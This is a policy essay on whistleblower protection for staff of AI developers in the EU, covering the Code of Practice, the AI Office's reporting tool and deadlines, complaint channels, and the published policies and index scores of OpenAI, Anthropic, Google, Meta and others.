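The Code addressed retaliation before the AI Act expressly did. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, writes that Signatories have been expected to comply since August 2025, a year before Article 87 began to apply. But artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes that year as a grace period in which providers could work with the AI Office, so a Signatory that retaliated then risked its reputation more than a fine.

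### The word "publishing"

The indicator protects a person "publishing or providing information" to competent authorities, but this wording is ambiguous. If "to competent authorities" applies to both verbs, the indicator covers only information that reaches an authority. If it applies only to "providing", the indicator also covers someone who publishes a warning in a newspaper or on social media.

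The broader meaning of the indicator gives the word "publishing" a purpose, since people do not normally publish information to an authority. It would also protect an engineer who went straight to a journalist with confidential information about a risk. That would make the Code much more generous than the Directive, which protects public disclosure only under the conditions of Article 15. Even the signatories of the 2024 letter generally put public disclosure last.

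The drafters seem unlikely to have meant to protect disclosures to the press with the single word "publishing". Their March commitment covered only information for authorities, and they would have had good reason to add conditions if they had wanted to include the press, because a published description of a model's weakness can help an attacker. Signatories also recognise in the recitals that confidentiality obligations still apply as far as EU law requires. The narrower meaning is therefore safer to assume, although it makes "publishing" almost redundant. An employee who relied on the broader meaning would risk her job on a grammatical argument that she could not take to court.

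### What the AI Office can do with Measure 8.3

The Commission cannot fine a Signatory just for breaking the Code. But the AI Office can use the Code to decide what to ask a Signatory, and the answers can help show whether the Signatory has infringed the AI Act.

Signatories must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of their safety framework, which must describe how they allocate responsibility for systemic risk. They must review the framework at least every 12 months once a model is on the market, and record any failure to follow it. Under Measure 10.1, they must keep track of the processes, measures and key decisions in their risk management so that they can show the office on request that they follow the Code. The office could ask for a company's whistleblower policy, its survey results and an account of what happened after staff raised concerns.

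A request for a company's records might yield little. The final Code does not expressly require the statistics on reports and response times that the December draft proposed, so the company may not have compiled them. A company might also argue that personnel decisions are not part of its risk management, but that argument would be weak if it had dismissed someone for what she reported about a systemic risk.

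If the answers were unsatisfactory, the office could decide that the company was not following Commitment 8 and could no longer rely on it to show compliance with Article 55. The company would then have to show compliance in another way. The Code states in its objectives that even full adherence to it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

To impose a fine, the Commission would have to connect the retaliation to a breach of the Act. It could argue that a company which punishes people for reporting risks will hear about fewer of them, and so cannot assess and mitigate them properly. The company could reply that its tests were thorough regardless of how it treated one employee. The Commission would have a stronger case if the employee had reported that a test was faulty and was right. The breach would then be the faulty test, and the retaliation would help to show that managers knew about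 it. Article 101 also requires the Commission to take commitments under a code of practice into account when it sets a fine, and a Signatory that had broken its commitments could expect little credit for having made them.

Campaigners can also apply pressure. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025) quotes the Code's example about informing workers and publishing the whistleblower policy, and presents it alongside individual companies' records.

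Other parts of the Code may be more useful to an employee than Measure 8.3. Under Commitment 4, Signatories specify which systemic risks they will accept and decide on that basis whether to proceed with a model (reproduced in Zacherl's *Code of Practice*, 2025, an unofficial online edition by one of the drafters). An engineer who reports that her company released a model against its own criteria has more than her opinion that the model is dangerous. A breach of the Code is not automatically a breach of the Act, but the drafters based this commitment on Article 55, so she would have good reason to suspect a breach of the Act. That could bring her under the Directive, which lets employees bring a claim in court and reverses the burden of proof.

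### Who has signed and who has not

In September 2026, the European Commission's list named 21 companies that had signed the whole Code. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. The others are IBM, ServiceNow, WRITER, Cohere, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, LINAGORA, Pleias, Almawave, Domyn, Fastweb, Bria AI, Dweve, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta. Measure 8.3 also applies to xAI, which signed only the safety chapter. The safety chapter has no practical effect on a signatory until it develops a model with systemic risk.

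Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba have not signed the Code. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to show compliance, but this does not make it binding on companies that have not signed.

These companies still owe the duties in Article 55, and the Directive still protects their staff in Europe who report breaches. But they have not promised under the Code to refrain from retaliating against people who report dangers that break no law or who work outside Europe. The AI Office could try to hold them to a similar standard by adopting the reasoning that the Code's drafters used in March 2025, which derived a ban on retaliation from the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks. That duty applies to Meta as much as to OpenAI. But Article 55 does not mention employees, and a company that declined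 to sign the Code would certainly contest the claim that the Act already contained the same ban.

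## November 2025: the AI Office opens a reporting channel

The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter thought EU law still left a gap in whistleblower protection. On 10 July 2025, the day the Commission published the final Code, they recommended that the AI Office set up its own channel for reports about AI. In their statement, which accompanies the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they asked for anonymous communication and for the same rights that people have when reporting to a national authority, such as deadlines for a response, the option of going public, and clear rules on disclosing trade secrets.

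The AI Office opened the AI Act Whistleblower Tool, its online channel for confidential or anonymous reports, on 24 November 2025, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission encourages whistleblowers to report potential abuses of AI systems* (2025). The Commission could offer anonymity and deadlines on its own authority, but giving employees rights against their employers requires legislation.

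Much of what outsiders know about the channel's internal rules comes from AIWI, the campaign group that argued the AI Act was already covered as product-safety law. AIWI is not a detached observer, because it gave the AI Office expert advice while the office was drafting the channel's policies and public communications, a role AIWI discloses and describes as limited.

### Who can use the tool, and for what

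The tool is for people "professionally connected" to a provider of general-purpose AI models, or to a provider of AI systems that the AI Office supervises. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025) quotes the Commission's explanation of the phrase, which lists current and former employees, self-employed collaborators, shareholders, and members of a company's administrative, management or supervisory bodies. AIWI adds contractors and suppliers. People who work outside the EU can also use the tool, but they generally have no EU protection against retaliation.

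It is less clear whether the tool is also for staff of deployers, the organisations that use an AI system in their work. The European Commission's description mentions only providers, but *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*, a summary by Latvia's central bank, includes deployers of systems under the AI Office's direct supervision.

According to Latvijas Banka, reports can cover breaches of the rules on prohibited practices, transparency, high-risk systems and general-purpose models. At the launch, the Commission also welcomed information on "any other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust", as quoted by AIWI. The Commission's current description is "harmful practices or other violations", where "other" suggests that a harmful practice should also be a violation.

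A researcher who considers a lawful release dangerous could still report it through the tool. AIWI expects the office to assess such a concern and reply even if the report reveals no violation. But the Commission's broad invitation does not widen the Directive's protection. If her employer found out and dismissed her, she would be protected only if she had reasonable grounds to suspect an infringement.

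### A report from start to finish

Suppose the AI Office asks a company in Milan how outside experts tested its newest model. The company replies that the experts tested the version now on sale, but one of its engineers knows they received a weaker one, so the answer is misleading. On 11 January 2027 she opens the AI Office's reporting tool.

1. **Report.** She writes in Italian, though any official EU language would do, and leaves out her name. She can attach evidence in any relevant format, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* (2025).
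2. **Inbox.** The tool gives her a secure inbox, where she can follow the report's progress and answer the office's questions while staying anonymous.
3. **Acknowledgement.** The office confirms within seven working days, by 20 January, that it has received the report.
4. **Competence.** Within fourteen working days, by 29 January, it tells her whether it is competent to handle the case.
5. **Feedback.** Within three months, so in April, it tells her what it has done about the report. In exceptional circumstances it can take six months, until July.

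The time limits come from Pingen and are close to those the Directive sets for national authorities. The limit for deciding on competence improves on the Directive, which requires an authority without the necessary powers to pass a report on within a "reasonable time" but sets no number of days. If the engineer has chosen the wrong authority, she should know within three weeks.

The inbox is more useful than an anonymous letter because the office can reply with questions. Her first message may not say which version of the model the outside experts received or who decided to send it. If the office asks, she may be able to point it to the delivery record. This only works if she logs in again, since the office has no other way to reach someone who has given no contact details.

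The office can act before the three months end, but it has not promised to investigate within a set time. Its feedback in April might be only that it is still looking into the matter.

### Who learns the whistleblower's identity

The AI Office has a written confidentiality policy for the tool. According to AIWI, three designated staff members receive all reports, and the office needs the whistleblower's consent before it shares identifying information with third parties. AIWI adds that it cannot verify how well this works in practice.

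The software seems to come from an outside supplier, EQS Group, which sells reporting systems. PPC Land found the company's name on the AI Office's separate complaints tool, which runs on the same platform as the whistleblower tool. AIWI describes the platform as ISO-certified, meaning it has been audited against an international standard.

Encryption and a small circle of readers do little to protect the engineer if the contents of her report identify her. If she attaches an email that her manager sent to four people, and the AI Office quotes it in a letter to the company, the manager can narrow the source to those four. The office could instead ask several developers which version of each model their outside testers had received. This question would not attract attention, because Mondaq reports that the first formal requests of August 2026 already covered independent evaluations of models.

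#### Referral to a national authority

Some reports will concern AI systems that national authorities supervise, such as recruitment software from a company that does not make the underlying model. AIWI says the office will refer these cases to the appropriate national channel. The office would need the whistleblower's consent to pass on her name, but a detailed account of a meeting can also identify her. She would do better to ask through the inbox what the office intends to send, and to whom, before she agrees.

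A referral could also fail because the report is anonymous. Some national authorities do not accept anonymous reports, as Koivula and Koch note, so a whistleblower who reported anonymously to the AI Office may have to choose between giving her name and abandoning the report.

The rule on consent probably has an exception. AIWI writes that the office has committed to the confidentiality standards that the Directive sets for national authorities. Those standards allow disclosure without consent where the law requires it, but the authority must normally warn the whistleblower first and explain its reasons in writing.

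#### The accused company and the file

The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees a company facing a fine access to its file, subject to legitimate interests in confidentiality, and the Commission has to balance the two.

According to PPC Land, when a company that builds on another company's model complains to the Commission, the accused party can obtain access to the file, including documents that contain personal data. The Commission keeps the data for ten years after closing the case. These rules come from the privacy statement for these complaints, so they may not apply to the whistleblower tool. But a model provider facing a fine because of a whistleblower's report will also want to see the evidence.

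The Commission has exposed a whistleblower in this way before. In 1973 Stanley Adams, who worked for the Swiss drug company Hoffmann-La Roche, told the Commission about the company's breaches of competition law. The Commission later gave the company copies of documents he had supplied, which the company used to identify him, and the Swiss authorities arrested him. In 1985 the European Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that the Commission had breached its duty of confidentiality and made it liable for half of his loss. He bore the other half partly because he had not warned the Commission that the documents could identify him.

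The AI Office can reduce this risk by treating a report as a lead. If the engineer in Milan tells it that a delivery record exists, the office can demand the record from the company under Article 91 of the AI Act. The file then contains the company's own answer, so the office may not need to rely on her copy. This works less well if the company destroys the record or denies that it exists.

### The legal basis for the channel

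The Whistleblower Directive binds the member states, so its rules on deadlines, staff training and confidentiality do not apply directly to the AI Office. The office chose to adopt the Directive's confidentiality standards anyway, a decision that AIWI calls unprecedented for an EU-level body.

A voluntary commitment can still have legal effects. EU courts generally hold an institution to the rules it has published about its own conduct unless it has good reasons to depart from them. If an official revealed the engineer's name, she could complain to the European Ombudsman or sue the EU for damages, as Adams did, but neither would get her job back.

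#### Article 6(4): protection for people who report to EU bodies

She can rely on Article 6(4) of the Directive for protection against her employer. Under that provision, people who report breaches within the Directive's scope to EU institutions, bodies, offices or agencies qualify for protection on the same conditions as people who report externally. The AI Office does not have to be a competent authority in the Directive's sense. If she has reasonable grounds for her report, she has the same protection as someone who reports to a national authority.

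Article 6(4) was of little use when the tool opened, in the middle of the gap year, because it covers only breaches within the Directive's scope. Creatives Unite quotes the Commission's warning that staff had no legal protection if they broke a non-disclosure agreement to report a possible breach of the Act. The Commission acknowledged the gap and stressed the tool's encryption, according to Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool*. Encryption could stop an employer from intercepting a report, but it could not help someone whose employer had worked out who sent it.

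On 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act extended the EU Whistleblower Directive to breaches of the Act. Since then, Article 6(4) of the Directive has protected people who report those breaches to the AI Office. The Directive's immunity from liability for disclosures necessary to reveal a breach now also covers these reports, which gives the Code's drafters most of the clarity they wanted on trade secrets.

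The AI Office has no power to enforce this protection, so the engineer in Milan would have to sue her employer in an Italian court. *EU launches world’s first whistleblower mailbox for AI*, which the campaign group Blueprint for Free Speech published to welcome the tool, wrongly refers to the office's "powers to protect whistleblowers from retaliation".

To do so, she would have to prove that she had made a report, which is harder if she made it anonymously. She should therefore keep the acknowledgement and the login details for her inbox, because being able to open the inbox in front of a lawyer is good evidence that the report is hers.

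#### Going public after a report to the AI Office

It is uncertain whether the engineer could go public if the AI Office took no action and gave her no feedback within six months. Article 15 would allow her to go to the press if a national authority had behaved this way, but the article refers to reports made under the Directive's rules for national authorities and to the deadlines in those rules.

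She could argue that Article 6(4) puts her in the same position as anyone who reports externally, including when nobody acts on the report. Her employer could answer that Article 6(4) protects only the report to the AI Office, and that public disclosure has its own conditions, which mention only national deadlines. Her argument fits the Directive's purpose better, since the Commission is the only authority that can act on AI models, but she could lose her job if her interpretation were rejected.

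She could avoid the problem by sending the same report to a national authority, whose deadlines are part of national law. Article 6(4) weakens the retaliation part of Koivula and Koch's argument for preferring national authorities, but a national report still makes sense for someone who may later want to go public. The drawback is that a second group of officials learns about the case.

### Two complaint routes that require names

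By the end of July 2026, the European Commission had described two more channels for complaints to the AI Office. Its *AI Act complaints tool* handles complaints under Article 85 of the AI Act, and its *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) handles those under Article 89(2). A downstream provider is a company that builds its own AI system on another company's model.

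| | Whistleblower Tool | Complaints tool (Article 85) | Downstream channel (Article 89(2)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | People professionally connected to a provider | Any person or organisation | Downstream providers |
| Subject | Models and AI systems that the AI Office supervises | AI systems that the AI Office supervises | Model providers' duties under Articles 53 to 55 |
| Name required | No | Yes | Yes |
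| Form | Online report, secure inbox | Online form | Signed form, sent by email |

People who use the complaints tool must also name the country where the incident occurred. The AI Office may pass the complaint to a national authority if the complainant agrees. A downstream provider must explain why it qualifies as one and give reasons for its complaint. Both routes give complainants a reference number, but the Commission's pages on them mention no deadline for a reply.

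An employee who knows that a model's safety evaluation was false cannot use either complaint route, because the Article 85 tool excludes breaches of Articles 53 to 55 and the other route is open only to companies. If her concern is about her company's chatbot, she could use the Article 85 tool but would have to give her name. She would not necessarily lose her whistleblower protection by using the tool, because Article 6(4) covers reports to EU bodies and does not prescribe a channel.

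PPC Land points out that a downstream provider has to complain openly about a supplier its own product depends on. Many start-ups will probably keep quiet. An engineer at such a start-up may know that the model's documentation is false. She could try the whistleblower tool, because the Directive covers breaches at another organisation that a person is in contact with through work, but the AI Office would have to accept that a customer's employee is "professionally connected" to the model provider.

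### Doubts about staff and enforcement

The channel's usefulness depends largely on whether anyone acts on the reports. AIWI listed unproven enforcement among the channel's limitations when it launched. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, written after enforcement began, still left open whether the new system would become established.

Staffing is the most concrete reason for doubt. Days before enforcement began, the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The experts who recommended the channel had also wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, and the whole team implementing the AI Act to 200. The three people who receive the reports are unlikely to have all the expertise needed to judge them themselves, for example when a report concerns a flawed test for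 biological risks.

In the office's favour, it sent its first formal requests within a month of gaining its powers, on 24 August 2026 according to Mätzler or 29 August according to Mondaq. Nobody outside the office knows whether a whistleblower prompted any of them. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expected more corrective orders than large fines in the first year. Reporting would still have a purpose, because the engineer in Milan may care more about a proper test of the model than about a fine.

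Beri (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies*, suggests that whistleblower programmes work better if they have five features: financial rewards, protection, anonymous reporting, adequate staff and funding, and advice for people considering a report. The AI Office's channel offers anonymity and, according to AIWI, advice on the process. Since August 2026 the Directive has added protection, at least for people whose work falls under EU law. The office appears short of staff and pays no rewards.

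The lack of rewards could matter at companies where staff hold valuable equity. An engineer who reports a breach may lose a lot of money if the company's value falls, and the Directive does not compensate her for this loss because it is not retaliation. However, case studies cannot easily separate the effect of rewards from other differences between programmes. Rewards might also attract speculative reports that a small office would struggle to sort.

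### Anonymous reports and the rights of the accused

uncutnews.ch's *KI unter Generalverdacht*, a polemical German-language article, attacks the tool as an office for anonymous denunciation. It argues that people can accuse a company without being accountable for what they say, that nothing protects the wrongly accused, and that a mere suspicion can lead to investigations and delays whose costs arise long before a court hears the case.

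Companies have safeguards against unfounded reports. An anonymous report does not prove an infringement, and before fining a model provider the Commission must present its preliminary findings and let the provider respond. The provider can then challenge any fine in court. The Directive also requires member states to penalise people who knowingly make false reports.

That penalty does little against a liar whom nobody can identify. A competitor could pose as an employee, and the AI Office could not easily check whether an anonymous person has a professional connection to the company. It can ask for details that only an insider would know and discard reports that fail the test, but an innocent company may still lose time and pay legal fees during an inquiry. Requiring names would deter some false reports, but also some true ones from people who fear for their jobs.

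The article's stronger criticism is that outsiders cannot see how the office decides which reports to pursue. Statistics would help. The Directive calls for member states to send the Commission yearly figures, where available centrally, on the reports their authorities receive and the investigations that follow. The Commission does not appear to have published similar figures for its own tool, so outsiders cannot tell how many reports it has received or how many led to an investigation. It could publish annual totals without identifying anyone, although a breakdown by company might be risky while the numbers are small.

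## 2024–2026: what AI developers promise their own staff

Most people who notice something wrong at work tell their employer before they tell a regulator. According to SEC figures for 2021, cited in AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), three quarters of successful whistleblowers had first raised the matter internally. Many concerns about AI models will therefore reach the developer's reporting channel long before they reach the AI Office, if they ever do.

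OpenAI published its whistleblower policy in October 2024, five months after the dispute over its exit agreements. Anthropic published part of its own in December 2025. AIWI wrote at the time that Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral had published only fragments of theirs or nothing at all. Google, Mistral and xAI had all accepted Measure 8.3 of the Code of Practice, which lists publishing the policy among its examples, but this was evidently not enough to make them do it.

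### OpenAI

In the three-page first version of the policy, OpenAI (2024) told staff that they had a responsibility to speak up about misconduct. In the current 13-page version, dated 12 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) distinguishes between misconduct and "AI Safety Concerns". Misconduct means breaking the law or company policy, or creating a health and safety risk at work. An AI Safety Concern is any good-faith concern that the company's technology could harm customers, other people or society, so employees need not suspect that anyone has broken a rule. OpenAI promises not to retaliate over either kind of report, which goes further than the Directive.

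The company handles the two kinds of report differently. It aims to acknowledge a report of misconduct within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days, well inside the Directive's limits of seven days and three months. An investigator then gathers documents and interviews the people involved. In some cases, including those about retaliation, the company may contact the employee again 30 to 45 days after closing the investigation.

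Under OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy, the Compliance team reviews safety concerns with experts. They ask whether the right people are making the decision and have enough information. OpenAI sets no deadline for this review and states that it is not a formal investigation. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lists the new deadlines among the policy's main improvements, but those deadlines appear only in the section on misconduct.

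Suppose a researcher reports that a filter against questions about biological weapons is too weak. Compliance finds that senior managers had seen the test results and decided to release the model anyway. The review could end there, leaving the filter unchanged. In OpenAI's defence, a compliance officer is in no position to overrule a technical judgement, and the researcher at least learns that the managers knew. Under the policy, she can then report to an outside authority without telling the company.

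How OpenAI classifies a report can also depend on whether a breach was intentional. An intentional breach of its AI safety policies is misconduct, whereas failure to comply with the Preparedness Framework, its rules for managing severe risks, is listed as a safety concern. If a team has skipped a required test, an engineer may not know whether it did so on purpose. In Europe, it would help her to write that she suspects a breach of the AI Act, if she has reason to, because any breach of the law counts as misconduct.

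#### The terms for Europe

An EU appendix to OpenAI's policy extends it to former employees, job applicants and everyone else whom Article 4 of the Directive protects. The appendix applies in member states "with 50 or more employees", which presumably means those where OpenAI has at least 50 employees. The Directive still protects employees in smaller offices against retaliation, but the appendix omits this.

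The appendix also overstates the protection for employees who go public. It suggests that an employee may be protected if she reported "internally and/or to a competent authority" and nobody took appropriate action. Under Article 15, an unanswered internal report is not normally enough, so an engineer who relied on OpenAI's wording and went to a newspaper could lose the Directive's protection. She could argue that the company should not punish her for following its own policy, but she would bear the risk of that argument failing.

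#### Leaks and criticism

OpenAI's examples of misconduct include leaks to the media and taking company documents outside its IT system "unless protected by law". Staff are therefore supposed to report a colleague who copies files, even though she may be collecting evidence of a breach, which recital 92 of the Directive allows. The exception protects her only if she and her colleagues know when the law applies. In a statement accompanying the policy, OpenAI (2026) added that current and former employees must still keep trade secrets confidential, subject to their right to make protected disclosures.

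The main text of the policy does not mention non-disparagement agreements. OpenAI dropped its standard clause in 2024, but a departing employee who reads only the policy will not learn whether she may criticise the company.

#### AIWI's assessment

AIWI had made 13 recommendations on the old policy and found that the new one at least partly addressed eight, including three of the five it considered critical. The new policy still lacked a right of appeal, a direct route to the board's safety committee and evidence that Compliance is independent of the company's executives. AIWI had discussed its criticisms with OpenAI's leadership, which said it was already revising the policy, so it is hard to tell how much the campaign contributed.

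AIWI also doubts that employees could enforce the promise of non-retaliation beyond what the law already requires, because American employment contracts usually allow dismissal at will. Employers in the EU generally need a reason to dismiss someone, and a court there may give a written promise more weight. Whether the promise is enforceable matters most when an employee reports a danger that breaks no law, because the employee then has no claim under the Directive.

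### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* contains the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. Under the July 2026 version, staff can report a suspected breach of these rules anonymously or by name. They can choose between the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, and at least one executive who does not report to that officer. If the report concerns the officer's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. The board receives quarterly updates on all such reports, and the company must notify it promptly if a report proves correct and involves a material safety risk.

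Anthropic published a more detailed policy on these reports in December 2025. According to AIWI, the policy did not cover other misconduct, which Anthropic handled under unpublished policies. An outsider therefore could not tell what Anthropic promised an engineer who reported a breach of data protection law.

A breach of Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy need not be illegal, so Anthropic protects some reports that the Directive does not. But the company can also change the policy. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) criticises Anthropic because version 3.0 of the policy weakened its commitment to pause development. That change also reduced what staff could report as a breach. OpenAI's definition of a safety concern avoids this weakness because it depends on possible harm.

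An Anthropic employee worried about a danger that the Responsible Scaling Policy permits has two other channels, according to the company's transparency page: an emergency system for incidents involving harmful use of its services, and a forum for suggesting safety improvements. The company describes only the channel for reporting breaches of the policy as anonymous.

Anthropic is much clearer than OpenAI about non-disparagement. It promises that no non-disparagement clause will stop employees, candidates or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns about the company, or from revealing that the clause exists. A former employee could therefore say in an interview that the company's safety plan is inadequate, but would still have to protect its confidential information. The promise may not cover criticism unrelated to safety.

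Anthropic also relies on its staff to check what it tells the public. It shares its unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees and expects them to object if the published versions leave out too much, which they can do only if they trust that objecting is safe.

AIWI calls Anthropic the first major AI company to publish such a policy without pressure from regulators or a scandal, but it is doubtful that there was no regulatory pressure. Drew's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* cites the AI Act and California's SB 53 as laws that require whistleblower protections, and Anthropic published its SB 53 compliance framework in the same month as the policy.

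| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Is the policy public? | Yes | Only the part on breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy |
| Who may report? | Anyone who works for OpenAI or provides services to it; more people where EU law requires | Staff; according to AIWI, apparently also research partners |
| Lawful safety concerns? | Yes | Yes, if they concern a breach of the Responsible Scaling Policy; otherwise through a general forum |
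| Anonymous reports? | Yes | Yes, for breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy |
| Who looks into them? | Misconduct: usually Compliance, Employee Relations or Security. Safety concerns: Compliance, with experts | The Responsible Scaling Officer or another designated recipient |
| Non-disparagement | Main text silent | No clause may prevent public safety concerns |

### Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft

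For companies that have not published a full policy, the best evidence comes from the Future of Life Institute (2025), which scored the policies of eight companies in November 2025. It used 29 criteria, scored from 0 to 10, in five categories, such as reporting channels and provisions specific to AI safety. The overall score is the average of the five categories. The results predate both Anthropic's publication and OpenAI's revision.

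| Criterion | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.9 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Policy easy to find | 0 | 10 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| Range of people protected | 10 | 3 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Reports about broken AI safety commitments | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Anonymous two-way reporting | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Impartial person to receive reports | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
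| Exceptions to confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements | 10 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Acknowledgement within seven days | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Google came first by a small margin, with 4.9 out of 10. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, praised its openness about its whistleblower policy, according to Fortune (2025), but the institute gave it 2 out of 10 for how easily the people covered can find the policy. AIWI's campaign page *AI Companies* refers to a comparison of more than 70 companies in the Netherlands in which Google was among the bottom three. Both results can be right, since all the companies the institute rated scored low.

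Meta had an anonymous channel and used an outside provider, but it scored zero for protecting reports about AI safety. An engineer there could apparently report fraud anonymously and expect the company to treat the report as legitimate, but had no comparable assurance when reporting a dangerous model. xAI did worse, although it scored 7 for the range of misconduct its policy covers. A zero may mean that the company offers no protection or that the institute found no evidence of any.

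The bottom row of the table is surprising because the Directive sets the same deadline. The scores do not prove that these companies were breaking the law in Europe. The companies may have had separate European policies, and the deadline binds them whatever their global policies say. But an employee in Paris who read only the global policy would not have known when to expect an answer.

The institute did not score Mistral in 2025. Microsoft has signed the Code of Practice, but neither the institute's index nor AIWI's campaign rates the company, so its promises cannot be compared with other developers' on the same scale.

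### The 2026 AI Safety Index

The July 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index covers nine companies, including Mistral, and uses evidence collected up to 3 June. A panel of seven researchers and governance experts graded each company from A to F in six domains, and the institute averaged the grades. It also sent the companies a survey with 16 questions about whistleblowing. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai replied, while xAI and Mistral did not.

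Whistleblowing falls under the domain of governance and accountability, where Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, Meta a D+, and xAI and Mistral an F. Three of the domain's four indicators concern whistleblowing: how open the company is about its policy, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated people who spoke up. The fourth concerns the company's structure and mandate, so the grades don't measure whistleblower protection alone. Each reviewer could weight the indicators differently, and the Future of Life Institute keeps the individual grades confidential.

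In the index, the institute calls the quality scores of Meta's policy "reasonable" but adds that Meta undermines the policy by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent. The quality score had been 2.2 the previous autumn, but Meta had not answered the institute's survey then, so the improvement may partly reflect better disclosure.

The best-known dispute involves Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Meta. In its 2025 review of the companies' records, Future of Life Institute quotes the British member of parliament Louise Haigh, who said that Wynn-Williams faced a $50,000 fine each time she breached an order not to disparage Meta. Meta responded that she had signed the agreement voluntarily and must abide by it. The same review notes that the National Labor Relations Board, a US agency, had found some of Meta's confidentiality and non-disparagement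 clauses illegal.

### What insiders told AIWI

AIWI launched its campaign for published whistleblowing policies in July 2025, and it has more than 35 signatories. AIWI distinguishes publishing a policy from publishing evidence of how well the system works, such as the number of reports, their outcomes and complaints of retaliation. None of the six AI companies it tracks regularly publishes that evidence. By contrast, 54% of the 70 Dutch companies in a 2024 study that AIWI cites published statistics on their whistleblowing cases.

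Such statistics would need careful reading, since a low number of reports can mean that employees are afraid to report. AIWI also cites a 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed US companies. Firms with more reports tended to pay fewer and smaller government fines, so a high number may well be a good sign.

AIWI has also interviewed and surveyed current and former staff of leading AI companies, and reports that a large share did not know or understand their employer's whistleblowing system. One respondent felt uncomfortable even asking about it. Another expected that using the official channels would lead to "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. A former insider said that managers automatically learned who had taken part in training on internal reporting. When the AI Office's channel opened, AIWI quoted respondents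 who wanted a dedicated place to report where they could be sure they were allowed to share information.

AIWI gives no sample size or response rate and does not break the answers down by company. People who distrust their employer may also be more willing to talk to a whistleblowing group. The quotations are good evidence that such fears exist, but they cannot show how many employees share them. Still, even a well-written policy will protect few employees if they are afraid to ask about it.

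AIWI's warning about the danger of internal reporting rests on a weaker argument. It cites research that internal whistleblowers account for more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under US federal whistleblower laws. But if nine in ten whistleblowers report internally first, internal whistleblowers will make up about nine in ten cases even if reporting internally is no riskier than going to a regulator. A better reason for caution is that an employer can only retaliate against someone it suspects, and a signed internal report identifies the whistleblower.

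### The dismissal of January 2026

In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive. According to Sayidali and colleagues, who argue for stronger whistleblower laws, this happened within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, and that her departure was unrelated to those concerns. She denies the accusation.

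The timing fits both accounts. A company that wanted to punish her would probably have acted soon after she objected. But a safety executive may object to something almost every month, so any dismissal would come soon after an objection. If an employee did complain of discrimination, OpenAI could not ignore the complaint just because the person accused had criticised a launch.

To decide between the two accounts, it would help to know when the complaint arrived, whether the people who dismissed her knew of her objections, and how the company had treated others accused of similar conduct. The company holds nearly all of this information, and some of it concerns another employee's private affairs, so outsiders have no good basis for choosing either account.

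In Europe, the reversed burden of proof would help an employee only if the concern she raised counted as a report of a breach, which could be difficult to show. OpenAI encourages staff to discuss safety concerns in the normal course of business, which makes sense because their colleagues understand the technical details. However, someone who objects in a launch meeting may have no record of what she said. An employee who thinks a launch would break the law is better protected if she also sends Compliance a written report and keeps the acknowledgement.

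OpenAI's policy would not settle such a dispute either. It excludes "honest feedback or performance management" from the definition of retaliation, so the parties would then dispute whether the feedback was honest.

The dismissal can affect people who will never know what happened. Sayidali and colleagues say that it sends a message to everyone still at the company. If her coworkers believe that she lost her job for objecting, some of them will keep quiet next time, even if OpenAI's explanation is true. The company could try to reassure them by disclosing its evidence, but that would harm the employee who complained.

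### Do staff speak openly?

In October 2025, an open letter called for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. By the 2026 index's count, six current employees of Anthropic, five of Google DeepMind and four of OpenAI have signed it, although their employers may well be trying to build superintelligence. In 2024, by comparison, all four current OpenAI employees who signed the call for a right to warn did so anonymously.

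Fifteen people are a tiny fraction of the staff of these three companies, though, and nobody at Meta, xAI or Mistral signed. The numbers don't show whether the others held back out of fear or disagreement, since many employees presumably oppose such a ban. Signing a general appeal also required no inside knowledge and revealed nothing about the employer, so a company can tolerate it much more easily than an engineer's statement that its latest model failed a safety test. Discussing their work with outsiders seems riskier for employees, at least according to Mikita Balesni's disputed account of why OpenAI dismissed him.

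Public resignations are weak evidence of an open culture. The Future of Life Institute describes OpenAI's history as marked by resignations over safety. These resignations show that former employees can speak, but employees who felt free to object and thought it would help would have had less reason to leave. Those who leave also lose access to the tests and documents that made their warnings valuable.

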